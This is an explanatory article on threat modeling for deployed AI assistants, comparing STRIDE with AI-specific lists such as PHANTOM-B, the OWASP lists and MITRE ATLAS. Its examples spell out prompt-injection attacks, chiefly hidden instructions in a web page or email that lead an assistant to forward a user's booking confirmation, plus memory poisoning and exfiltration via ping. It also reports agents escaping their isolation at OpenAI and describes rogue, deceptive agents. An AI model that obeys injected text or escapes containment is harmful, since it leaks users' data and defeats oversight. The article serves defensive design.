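# Structured threat modeling for deployed AI assistants and the evidence on how well it works

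## What threat modeling is and what an AI assistant adds

Threat modeling is the practice of working out what can go wrong with a system and what to do about it, ideally before anything goes wrong. It developed in software security. A team draws a diagram of the system, uses it to look for threats, and records what it found and how it will respond in a document called the threat model. Most teams use a threat taxonomy, a short list of threat categories that helps people think of specific threats or sort them. Some also use a threat catalogue, a much longer list of specific threats, often with countermeasures.

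Microsoft did much to spread threat modeling. In *STRIDE chart*, Shostack (2007) recalled that the company used to ask its developers to brainstorm, and had found that brainstorming "works a lot better with some structure". He was writing about boxed software, and it is much less clear whether working from a list of categories helps people foresee what goes wrong with an AI assistant. An AI assistant is a product in which a language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text) converses with users and may search, remember and act through tools.

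ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their AI systems. Under the standard, threat modeling should include regular reviews and address attacks specific to AI. The provision gives examples of such attacks but doesn't prescribe a list of categories.

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations and found no consensus on what threat modeling is, though everyone thought it was important. Some people use "threat" to mean the attacker, while others use it to mean what might go wrong. The second meaning is the useful one for AI assistants, because a lot can go wrong with them without an attacker.

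### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran the threat modeling process at Microsoft, reduces threat modeling to four questions. A team first asks what it is working on, then what can go wrong, then how it will respond, and finally whether it did a good job.

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains that the plain wording is deliberate. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that tries to analyse everything it has ever built ends up reopening old decisions, which are hard to change. Asking "What can go wrong?" allows people who do not know the jargon to take part and avoids arguments about what counts as a threat. "What are we going to do about it?" covers more than fixes, since a team can reduce a risk, remove it, pass it to someone else or accept it. Sometimes the right response is to drop a feature, such as a sign-up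 step that collects pictures of identity documents nobody will look at again.

The question "Did we do a good job?" is hard to answer. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for Microsoft's developer magazine, that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Shostack suggests checking whether there is a diagram, whether the team filed bugs and fixed them, whether its members would recommend the exercise to a colleague, and whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer problems than before. Most of these checks establish that people did the work and found it worthwhile, but only a comparison with problems that surfaced later can help show whether they foresaw anything.

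### Drawing the system

Teams usually answer "what are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Outside parties are people, websites and other systems beyond the team's control. Processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows are arrows that show information moving between the other elements. Microsoft added the trust boundary, a dotted line where data passes between parts that the team trusts differently. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, defines it as a boundary between two sides that operate at different privilege levels, while Hernan and colleagues say that "you don't trust what's on the other side".

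They also give rules of thumb for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it, and data never moves from a person to a store without a process in between. The first diagram in their own worked example, a system that collects sales figures, breaks the first rule because nobody reads from the database. The customer had not mentioned readers, but leaving them out hides threats because they may see data they shouldn't.

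Now take a consumer assistant. It deals with three outside parties: the user, the websites it can open, and the mail service where the user has an account. Three processes do the work. A chat front end takes the user's messages and displays replies, the model produces text, and a tool runner carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, such as opening a page or sending an email. There are two stores, a conversation log and a memory of facts about the user that persists from one conversation to the next. Seven two-way flows join these parts:

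- user and front end
- front end and model
- front end and conversation log
- model and tool runner
- tool runner and memory
- tool runner and websites
- tool runner and mail service

That makes fifteen elements, near the small end of the 10 to 150 that Shostack reports for a typical Microsoft diagram.

Three of the flows, those to the user, the websites and the mail service, cross the edge of the company's system, so that edge is an obvious place for a trust boundary. Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B* that ordinary diagrams of this kind need no extension to cover language models, and he seems to be right about the symbols. Deciding where to draw the trust boundaries is harder. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary in its own right, which a team will miss if it draws a boundary only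 around the company's servers. The prompt is the single text the model receives, put together from the company's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched.

### The six STRIDE categories

STRIDE is the best-known taxonomy in software security. Each of its six letters stands for a way to violate a property that a secure system should have. The examples below are mostly Shostack's and come from ordinary software.

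| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating a person or a program | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code without permission | Altering a file on disk or a packet on the network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to it | Publishing a customer list on a website |
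| Denial of service | Availability | Making a system slow or unusable | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining powers one should not have | A limited user becoming an administrator |

Going through six categories for each of fifteen elements would mean ninety combinations to consider, a fair number of them pointless. Microsoft's teams began roughly that way. The company's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* describes big meetings in which people took each element of the diagram and looked for a spoofing threat, then a tampering threat, without much method. Then they noticed that some categories fit only some elements. A data store runs at no privilege level, so nobody can elevate their privilege through it. This led to a technique called STRIDE per element, which Hernan and colleagues set out as a table.

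| Element type | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |

For the example assistant, this gives 3 × 2 pairs for the outside parties, 7 × 3 for the flows, 2 × 3 for the stores and 3 × 6 for the processes, or 6 + 21 + 6 + 18 = 51 in total. The total depends on how the team counts. Microsoft makes an exception for stores that hold logs, since an attacker who floods or wipes a log can then deny having done something, so the conversation log adds a pair and brings the total to 52. A team that draws each direction of a two-way flow as a separate arrow has fourteen flows and 72 pairs before adding the one for the log. Each pair is only a prompt,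 which may yield several threats or none.

The table came more from experience than from theory, and reflected the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates. Shostack did not claim that it applied everywhere, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it. Hernan and colleagues also admitted that a team can protect every element separately and still not know that the whole is safe, because threats often appear only when the parts are combined.

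### What is new in an assistant

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's latest invoice to an outside address. The tool runner fetches the message over a properly authenticated connection and passes it on. The model receives the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's message as one run of text. If the model follows the stranger's line, its output calls for an email, and the tool runner sends it with the user's own permissions, without anyone having stolen a password.

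This is prompt injection, in which a model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the text is in a web page, document or email that the model reads. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) uses much the same email example and places prompt injection in an old class of security failures caused by mixing data with commands. The best-known example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form field, such as the one for a name.

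The resemblance can mislead, though, because SQL injection has a proper fix. The programmer passes the user's input to the database in a separate slot, whose contents the database never executes. A language model has no such slot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Developers can make it rarer and limit what it achieves. He likes a rule from an online exchange that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under that rule, the example assistant could not send mail on its own after opening a stranger's message, even to reply to the stranger, which may be what the user wanted it for.

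Prompt injection also undermines an older suggestion from Hernan and colleagues to spend less effort on flows that stay inside a trust boundary than on those that cross the internet. In the assistant, the flow that delivers the stranger's sentence runs between the tool runner and the model, inside the boundary.

An assistant can also give a harmless answer to a request in one run and a bad answer to the same request in another, so a team has to consider the range of possible behaviour, including rare extremes. In conventional software, a one-in-a-billion fault matters mainly because an attacker can set up the conditions that trigger it. A popular assistant handles so many requests that rare faults occur without an attacker. Microsoft notes that a behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. It advises teams not to rank threats by multiplying impact by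 likelihood, since a small likelihood makes severe harms look negligible. Teams should instead prioritise threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the kind of response.

Variation in a model's behaviour conflicts with another assumption behind STRIDE per element, stated outright by Microsoft in 2007, that a given design faces a fixed set of threats. A company can replace the model in the example with a newer one that behaves differently without changing anything in the diagram. Some of the change may be emergent behaviour, which nobody specified and which appears only when someone trains or uses the model. ETSI therefore tells developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* describes threat modeling as an ongoing mindset rather than a one-time checklist.

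The element table treats the user as an outside party with two threat categories: someone may impersonate the user, or the user may deny having done something. Microsoft reasoned that the other four categories make little sense for a human being. That is reasonable for a file server, but an assistant's user can be a customer, a victim or an attacker, and possibly all three. Someone who acts on confident but wrong advice about a medicine suffers user harm, which is harm that the assistant does to the person using it, with or without an attacker. Someone who has the assistant draft a letter to defraud a neighbour engages in misuse, which is the use of an assistant by its own user to harm others. Neither requires anyone to get past an access control. Shostack had already called modeling people an open problem in 2008, citing phishing as evidence.

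### Three views, and a way to score them

People who accept all this still disagree about what a team should do in practice. Some think a general security checklist such as STRIDE remains the right tool, because an assistant is still software with accounts, data stores and network connections. Others think teams need lists written for AI, because models fail in ways that general categories do not bring to mind. A third group thinks the team should start with the people who could get hurt and how they use the product, and only then turn to categories. The views can be combined. Shostack, for example, applies STRIDE to the whole system and a separate eight-item list to the parts that contain a language model.

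Two measures help in comparing them. Precision is the share of reported threats that assessors judge correct. Recall is the share of the threats on a reference list that the analysts found. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, write them in terms of true positives (TP, correct threats), false positives (FP, incorrect ones) and false negatives (FN, threats the team overlooked):

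Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If experts draw up a reference list of 40 threats to the example assistant and a team reports 20 threats, 16 of which match the list, the team's precision is 16/20, or 80%, and its recall is 16/40, or 40%. A second team that reports 60 threats, 30 of which match, has a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%. The second team's engineers have to rule out 30 false alarms, while the first team has missed 24 real threats. Which is worse depends on what those 24 threats were, and neither measure accounts for severity.

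Recall also depends on the quality of the reference list. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it was realistic, applied under the stated assumptions and matched an entry in a published catalogue. That rule is reasonable for a well-understood kind of system, but a team that spotted a new kind of failure in an AI assistant, one not yet in any catalogue, would lose precision and gain no recall.

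## The case for a general checklist: STRIDE applied to an assistant

Security engineers have long built safe systems out of parts they do not trust. An operating system, for example, runs a program without trusting it and checks its requests for files and network connections. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities argue that developers should treat the model in an AI agent (a model that acts through tools, as the example assistant does) the same way. They recommend assuming nothing about how the model will behave and enforcing security in the software around it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the same comparison and treats the model as an untrusted user. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, had already advised designers to regard a language model as a potential attacker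 and deny it whatever they would deny an attacker.

Treating the model as one more untrusted component doesn't require STRIDE, but it is the best reason to use it. On that view, the rest of the assistant is ordinary software, and most of the damage happens when that software acts on the model's output by sending an email, reading a file or opening a web address. STRIDE already gives engineers a list of threats to check for in such software. Shostack notes that threat modelers have used it for more than 25 years, though he thinks it can miss threats specific to language models. The six properties that STRIDE protects have stayed the same even as new attacks on models keep appearing.

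### Three of the 51 pairs

Here is what a team might find behind three of the 51 pairs that STRIDE per element gives for the example assistant.

*Tool runner, elevation of privilege.* The user asks the assistant to compare hotels in Lisbon. The tool runner opens a travel page whose owner has hidden white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find the latest booking confirmation in the user's mailbox and send it to a certain address. The model receives the page and outputs calls for a mailbox search and then an email, which the tool runner carries out with the user's permissions. The page's owner has, in effect, sent mail from an account they had no right to use. Engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The team could set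 up the tool runner so that, once a web page has entered the prompt, it refuses to email any address the user did not supply.

*Memory, tampering.* The same page could tell the assistant to remember something. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, including one that exploited a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app to let a malicious document or website plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text. The attack tampers with a data store and then discloses information over a data flow, so a team has two chances to notice it. One remedy is to let only the user's own messages write to memory.

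In an ordinary shop system, the repudiation threat is a customer who falsely denies placing an order. An assistant's user may truthfully deny sending an email, because the assistant was following instructions in a web page. A log that records only that the assistant sent a message at 9.14 cannot show whether the user requested it. The log must also include the text the model received, marked with the source of each part, and the tool calls that followed.

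An engineer who knows about prompt injection will find these threats without much trouble, but one who has never heard of it could read "tool runner, elevation of privilege", think of a bug in the code that handles web pages, and move on.

### Elements, interactions and reduction

STRIDE per element examines each part of the diagram separately. A variant, STRIDE per interaction, looks for threats to each exchange, treating the origin, the destination and the flow between them as one unit. "The tool runner hands a fetched page to the model" becomes its own item, so the team is less likely to forget that the page came from a stranger. The hotel attack still spans four exchanges: from website to tool runner, from tool runner to model, back to the tool runner, and on to the mail service. Each looks normal, and neither variant requires a team to trace the text through all four.

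Teams can shorten a long list through reduction, which means grouping similar elements that share a trust boundary and a technology, then analysing each group once. In the example, treating the four flows inside the company's system as one removes nine pairs, leaving 42. Merging the two stores as well leaves 39.

Saving effort this way is risky for an assistant. Reduction works when elements of the same kind face the same threats, but in an assistant the threat depends heavily on who wrote the text and whether the model will read it. The merged flows include the one that carries the hotel page to the model and the one that writes to the conversation log, which have little in common beyond their technology. The merged stores include both the memory and the log, although only the memory's contents go back into later prompts.

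### A healthcare assistant

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) is the most detailed published example. It applies STRIDE per element to the design of an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. The assistant draws on patient records and outside services such as a translator and a medical knowledge base. An orchestrator, the software that plans and runs the steps of each task, sits between the model and these records and services.

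Their diagram has five outside parties, 33 flows, seven processes and four stores. They allow four categories for a store, adding repudiation to the usual three, so the full analysis has 5 × 2 + 33 × 3 + 7 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 167 pairs. For lack of space they wrote up one element of each type, or 15 pairs.

They drew eight trust boundaries:

- the user
- the healthcare platform and its patient database
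- the external resources, such as the translator
- the orchestrator
- the language model
- the outside repository that supplies new versions of the model
- the software that stores and deploys those versions
- the monitoring software and its logs

The diagram gives the model its own boundary and treats everything that crosses it as untrusted, in line with the view of the model as an untrusted component. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), by the same researchers, explains that they assumed flows within a boundary were secure because the parts trusted each other. That assumption seems too generous for the orchestrator, since their later work includes attackers who poison the memory its parts share.

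Nagaraja and Bahsi sort threats into three types. Conventional threats, such as intercepting traffic or stealing a password, target the infrastructure. Adversarial threats, such as copying the model through repeated queries, target the machine-learning model itself. Conversational threats, such as prompt injection, work through the text the model reads.

The researchers drew the families from existing sources on threats, not from STRIDE. They started with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, then added conventional threats and two entries from a top-ten list for language-model applications by OWASP, a software security foundation. They write that they identified threats mainly from this collection. They used STRIDE to decide where to look and to sort what they found, but much of the knowledge about models came from AI-specific sources. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling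 and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a STRIDE analysis of a standard for connecting models to tools, also uses the OWASP list for threats to the model itself. So neither analysis shows that a general checklist is enough on its own.

The results also depend too much on how a team draws the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to run the model on the healthcare provider's own infrastructure, so they drew it as a process and considered all six categories. If they had rented it from another company, they say, they would have drawn it as an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. Drawing the example assistant's model that way would cut the total from 51 pairs to 47. Tampering with the model, the heading under which Nagaraja and Bahsi discuss indirect prompt injection, would disappear from the table, although the model would be just as easy to mislead.

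### From single threats to paths

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, rearranged their threats into attack-defence trees because a list of pairs does not show how one threat leads to another. The root of each tree is an attacker's goal: to interfere with medical procedures, to leak patient records or to cut off access to them. The branches are ways of reaching that goal. Each path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which is the attack itself. The trees attach each defence to the part of the path it makes harder.

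They score each step with the exploitability formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor is a fixed weight, and a higher result means an easier attack. A simple attack over the internet that needs neither an account nor a click gets the maximum score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The tree uses the highest score where an attacker can choose between steps, since the attacker will choose the easiest, and the lowest score where one step must follow another.

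The prompt-injection path requires any one of five preconditions: a hijacked account, a hijacked computer, a malicious user, a stolen access key or intercepted traffic. Before any defences are applied, the easiest precondition and the injection itself both score 3.89.

| What the provider hardens | Easiest precondition | Injection step | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
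| All five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| The injection step | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Both, with human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Hardening only one precondition achieves little, because the attacker can use another. Once the provider has hardened every precondition, adding human approval, the most expensive control, does not lower the score further, though the researchers still value it as a last resort.

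The numbers are uncertain because they come from comparable flaws in ordinary software and from assumptions about how much each control raises the difficulty, and nobody checked them by attacking a working system. The path also assumes that indirect injection requires the same five preconditions as direct injection. The owner of the hotel page needs none of them and only has to publish the page and wait, so the 1.62 in the second row would falsely reassure the team behind the example assistant. The tree is still better than the list because it makes the assumption explicit, so a reviewer can see it and object.

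### Where the categories strain

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. An engineer can call it elevation of privilege because the user has gained something the developer withheld, but the user's account has the same permissions as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi put jailbreaks under tampering. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) puts an email with a hidden instruction under four of the six STRIDE categories. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks on AI agents, including prompt injection. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, splits tampering in two.

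The disagreement matters because each category suggests a remedy as well as jogging people's memories. The usual defence against tampering is to check that nobody has altered the data, and the hotel page would pass that check because it arrives exactly as its owner wrote it. Nagaraja and Bahsi classified prompt injection as tampering, and first proposed filtering the input and training the model to reject bad prompts. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can keep rewording an attack. Elevation of privilege is an awkward label for the hotel attack, but it suggests the better remedy, which is to limit what the tool runner may do.

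The number of pairs is a smaller problem than critics suggest. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) lists "threat explosion" among STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses, but connecting the example assistant to one more service, such as a calendar, adds only one outside party and one flow, or five pairs. Ten more services add 50, which is tedious but manageable. The routes by which text from one service can cause an action in another grow much faster, from two with two services to 132 (12 × 11) with twelve. The hotel attack uses one of these routes, which STRIDE per element never lists.

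Beyer's other objection is harder to answer. STRIDE's categories help a team find people who do what they are not permitted to do, but do little to help it find people who do harm with the permissions they have. Beyer has in mind administrators and people who approve large payments, but an assistant fits the description well. Suppose the landlord writes to propose a higher rent, the user tells the assistant to deal with it, and the assistant accepts. Nobody has spoofed, tampered with or disclosed anything, and every permission check passes. Microsoft suggests asking which actions a system should never take, which could catch this case, but no STRIDE category leads to that question.

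### Containing damage whatever its cause

Defenders of the general approach can fairly reply that the team does not need to foresee why the assistant might send a bad email if it controls which emails the assistant can send. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes stopping prohibited actions "regardless of their cause", whether that is an attacker, an error by the model or a goal its developers never intended. Every action the model requests goes through a reference monitor, a small piece of software outside the model that permits or rejects the action according to a written policy. If the policy requires the user to approve all outgoing mail, the same rule stops both the stolen booking confirmation and the accepted rent rise.

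Their eleven cases partly support this. They find that the system let information flow where it should not have in all eleven, and that more than half involved permissions broader than the task needed. Both are old failings, and a STRIDE analysis could have identified them as information disclosure and elevation of privilege. However, the researchers chose the cases to illustrate their principles, so the count is weak evidence of how often such limits would help with assistants in general.

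Writing the policy is the hard part. Claude Code, a programming assistant, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. An attacker who hid instructions in a code file could make the assistant put a secret into the address for `ping` to look up, and the lookup would send the secret out. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no fixed program to fit permissions to, because its task changes with each request. A policy can also be enforced correctly and still not match what the user wanted, which the paper calls an open problem. People who have to approve every email may soon approve them without reading.

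The container can fail too. The same researchers describe an incident in which agents being tested with reduced safeguards at OpenAI got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They conclude that the monitor and everything it relies on must withstand attack by the model itself. A STRIDE analysis should therefore consider the model as a possible source of threats to every process it can reach.

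Containment limits an assistant's actions, but much of what an assistant does is talk. The researchers leave hallucination (confident false output) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) outside their scope. Nagaraja and Bahsi went further and assumed that the model's output was trustworthy, a remarkable assumption for a system that gives medical advice. If the example assistant tells its user to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, the advice reaches the user through the flow from the front end, which has to stay open for the product to work.

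## The case for threat lists written for AI

An analyst using STRIDE on the flow that carries the wrong dose would ask whether someone could alter the advice on its way to the user, read it, or block it. Encryption and a reliable server deal with all three threats, but the user still takes twice the safe dose. People who favour lists written for AI think this kind of failure is typical of language models, which can do serious harm through wrong output or through a decision that nobody should have left to them.

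They also have a point about what engineers know, since even Nagaraja and Bahsi needed AI-specific sources for their STRIDE analysis. A team may as well have one when it starts looking for threats.

Few advocates of AI-specific threat lists want to drop STRIDE. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call traditional security models essential but say they do not fully capture the ways AI systems are attacked. Advocates disagree about what to add, and the main lists differ a good deal in length and purpose.

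### PHANTOM-B: eight prompts for the parts with a model

Shostack's PHANTOM-B, published in July 2026, is the shortest of these lists. An analyst applies its eight prompts to each part of the diagram that contains a language model or chatbot, and still applies STRIDE to the whole system. In the example assistant, those parts are the front end and the model, so PHANTOM-B adds 16 prompts to the 51 STRIDE pairs. The table below paraphrases Shostack's questions and applies them to the assistant in the last column.

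| Prompt | Question | In the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How could someone slip instructions into the model's input? | The hotel page with hidden text |
| Hallucination | What if false output is worse than we hoped? | Advice to take a double dose |
| Anthropomorphization | Are we treating the model as a person? | Designers tell the model never to email strangers, and count on it to obey |
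| Non-explainability | Who will need an explanation of the output, and when? | The user asks why the assistant accepted the rent rise |
| Training issues | What if the training data is bad, by accident or on purpose? | A planted phrase makes the model recommend one pharmacy |
| Over-reliance | What does the model decide, and what does it control? | The assistant accepts the rent rise and nobody checks |
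| Missing security engineering | Did we do the ordinary security work? | The 51 STRIDE pairs |
| Biases | What biases does the model have, and can we accept them here? | A user with a small business asks for a ranking of job applicants |

The over-reliance prompt leads directly to the rent rise, which no STRIDE category did. Over-reliance, which is easy to confuse with anthropomorphization, means accepting a model's results because checking them takes time or money, or to avoid responsibility for them. Anthropomorphization means expecting a model to react as a person would, for instance by feeling guilty. Shostack applies this to instructions of the form "do not do X". A person would usually comply, but Shostack wonders whether the instruction only gives X more weight in the model's calculation. If he is right, adding a stern line to the standing instructions would be the easiest remedy for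 the hotel attack but also one of the weakest.

On non-explainability, Shostack puts the duty to explain on the company. A model asked for its reasons will make up plausible ones. To find out why the assistant accepted the rent rise, the company needs the same log that the repudiation threat called for. Both methods can therefore lead to the log, but an analyst using STRIDE might miss the need for it if they think of repudiation as a customer lying about an order.

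A team can do less with the training prompt, because a company that uses somebody else's model cannot change its training data and can only consider the risk when choosing a model. Shostack cites research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. This is a good reason to worry, but it does little to help a buyer tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

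PHANTOM-B has no entries for people who train models and no defences, which Shostack says change faster than the threats.

### OWASP's two lists

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked threat taxonomy with more explanation of each entry. OWASP published the third edition in August 2026. The ranking still comes mostly from a vote among practitioners, but recorded incidents now also affect it. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, traces the entries through the earlier editions.

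| 2026 entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2023 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 6 | Confidential data in a channel nobody authorised, including logs and tool calls |
| 3. Excessive Agency | 6 | 8 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
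| 4. Supply Chain | 3 | 5 | Compromised models, data or add-ons from outside |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 3 | Corrupted data at any stage, from training to retrieval |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 4, as Model Denial of Service | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, degrades the service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | 9, as Overreliance | Wrong but credible output that sways a person or a program |
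| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | – | Extraction of instructions and other text that the user does not see |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | – | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for the model |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | 5 | 2 | Unchecked output passed to other software |

Excessive agency is the most useful entry for the example assistant, mainly because three causes are listed under it. The tool runner has to read the mailbox to summarise the morning's mail. If it can also send mail, it has a function it does not need for that task. If it logs in with an account that can delete messages, it has excessive permissions, and if it accepts a rent rise without asking, it has excessive autonomy. Each cause suggests a change to the design. Elevation of privilege is less useful here because it directs attention to someone gaining power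 they should not have, and the designers gave the tool runner this power themselves.

Other entries are more specific about threats that STRIDE only partly covers. If a web page gets the assistant to read a thousand more pages, the service stays up, so an analyst looking for denial of service may see no problem, but the company pays for the extra usage. Respan points out that a limit on the number of requests does not stop a few very expensive ones, so the company also needs a limit on spending. The entry on improper output handling now covers chat windows that automatically load images named in the model's output. The planted memory in ChatGPT's Mac app used this route to send conversations to an attacker. If the example assistant keeps all its users' memories in one store and searches them by similarity, it could retrieve one user's facts for another even if nobody wrote a malicious instruction.

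OWASP published a companion list for agents in December 2025. The 2026 edition separates the two by what the model does: the older list covers a model that is a component in an application, and the agent list covers a model that is an actor. According to Cyber Security News, teams should use both once a model has tools, persistent memory and the right to execute actions. The example assistant has all of these. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that their project had already covered excessive agency but needed to go deeper. The ten entries for agents are:

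- Agent Goal Hijack: hidden instructions turn the agent to an attacker's ends
- Tool Misuse: the agent does damage with legitimate tools
- Identity and Privilege Abuse: leaked credentials let the agent act far outside its intended scope
- Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running
- Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes and runs a command that lets an attacker in
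- Memory and Context Poisoning: planted data skews later decisions
- Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: someone forges or intercepts messages between agents
- Cascading Failures: one fault spreads and grows from agent to agent
- Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a persuasive agent gets a person to approve something harmful
- Rogue Agents: an agent leaves its intended scope and acts harmfully or deceptively

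Several of these entries closely resemble ones on the older list. Goal hijack, for example, is largely prompt injection described by its effect. Human-agent trust exploitation adds a threat to the defence that looked safest for the example assistant, having the user approve every email. If the hotel page can influence the model, it can also influence how the model words the request for approval. Many people would say yes to "Send your booking details to the hotel to confirm your room?" A team that relies on approval should therefore have the tool runner, not the model, write the text the user sees, including the address the email will actually go to.

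The term "rogue agents" does not yet have a settled definition. Auth0, a company that makes login software, describes them as compromised agents, which suggests an attacker, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe misalignment and self-directed action, which don't require one. A team that adopts Auth0's narrower definition loses one of the few entries under which it might consider a model that goes wrong without an attacker.

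Next to STRIDE, the two short lists come out like this for the example assistant:

| List | What it raises that STRIDE did not | What it leaves to STRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Over-reliance (the rent rise), hallucination (the wrong dose), bias (the ranked applicants) | All ordinary security, which it covers with a single reminder |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Excessive agency (the rent rise), misinformation (the wrong dose), runaway costs | Stolen accounts, intercepted traffic, false denials |

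### ATLAS and the extensions of STRIDE

MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, maintains a threat catalogue called ATLAS. MITRE (2023) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS takes its format from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks.

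This arrangement makes up for a weakness of STRIDE per element, which does not trace the hotel attack's route through the system. An analyst who works through the ATLAS tactics in order has to ask what the attacker does next. In the hotel attack, the page's owner prepares the hidden text (resource development), the text manipulates the model (execution), and the booking confirmation leaves by email (exfiltration).

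The drawback of ATLAS is its size. In September 2025, it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By August 2026, it had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026). The combined number of techniques and sub-techniques rose 59% in less than a year, from 112 to 178. A team won't go through 178 entries in a design meeting. MITRE has added a filter by maturity, meaning the strength of the evidence for a technique, so a team can set aside techniques that have only worked in research. Shostack rates ATLAS as hard to learn and use, and PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and use. He is not a neutral judge, but he is probably right about a first session with engineers.

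Since ATLAS records what adversaries do, it has no place for the wrong dose, which the model can produce without one.

Other researchers have tried to adapt STRIDE to AI while keeping its letters. *ASTRIDE* adds an A for prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, poisoned context and interference with a model's reasoning. The platform also automates the analysis, using models to read the system diagram and propose threats. The new category doesn't fit well with the others, because each of STRIDE's six categories names a property that someone violates, while A names the kind of system under attack. The hotel attack therefore belongs under both A and information disclosure, and filing it under A alone doesn't identify what it damages.

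Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep six categories but give each a new meaning. (An older framework for protecting training data and other parts of a machine-learning system has the same name.)

| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake model service that collects users' prompts |
| Tampering | Poisoned data or a poisoned model |
| Repudiation | Lost records of where an output came from |
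| Information disclosure | Recovery of training data through repeated queries |
| Denial of service | Requests that waste computation |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting around the model's safety training |

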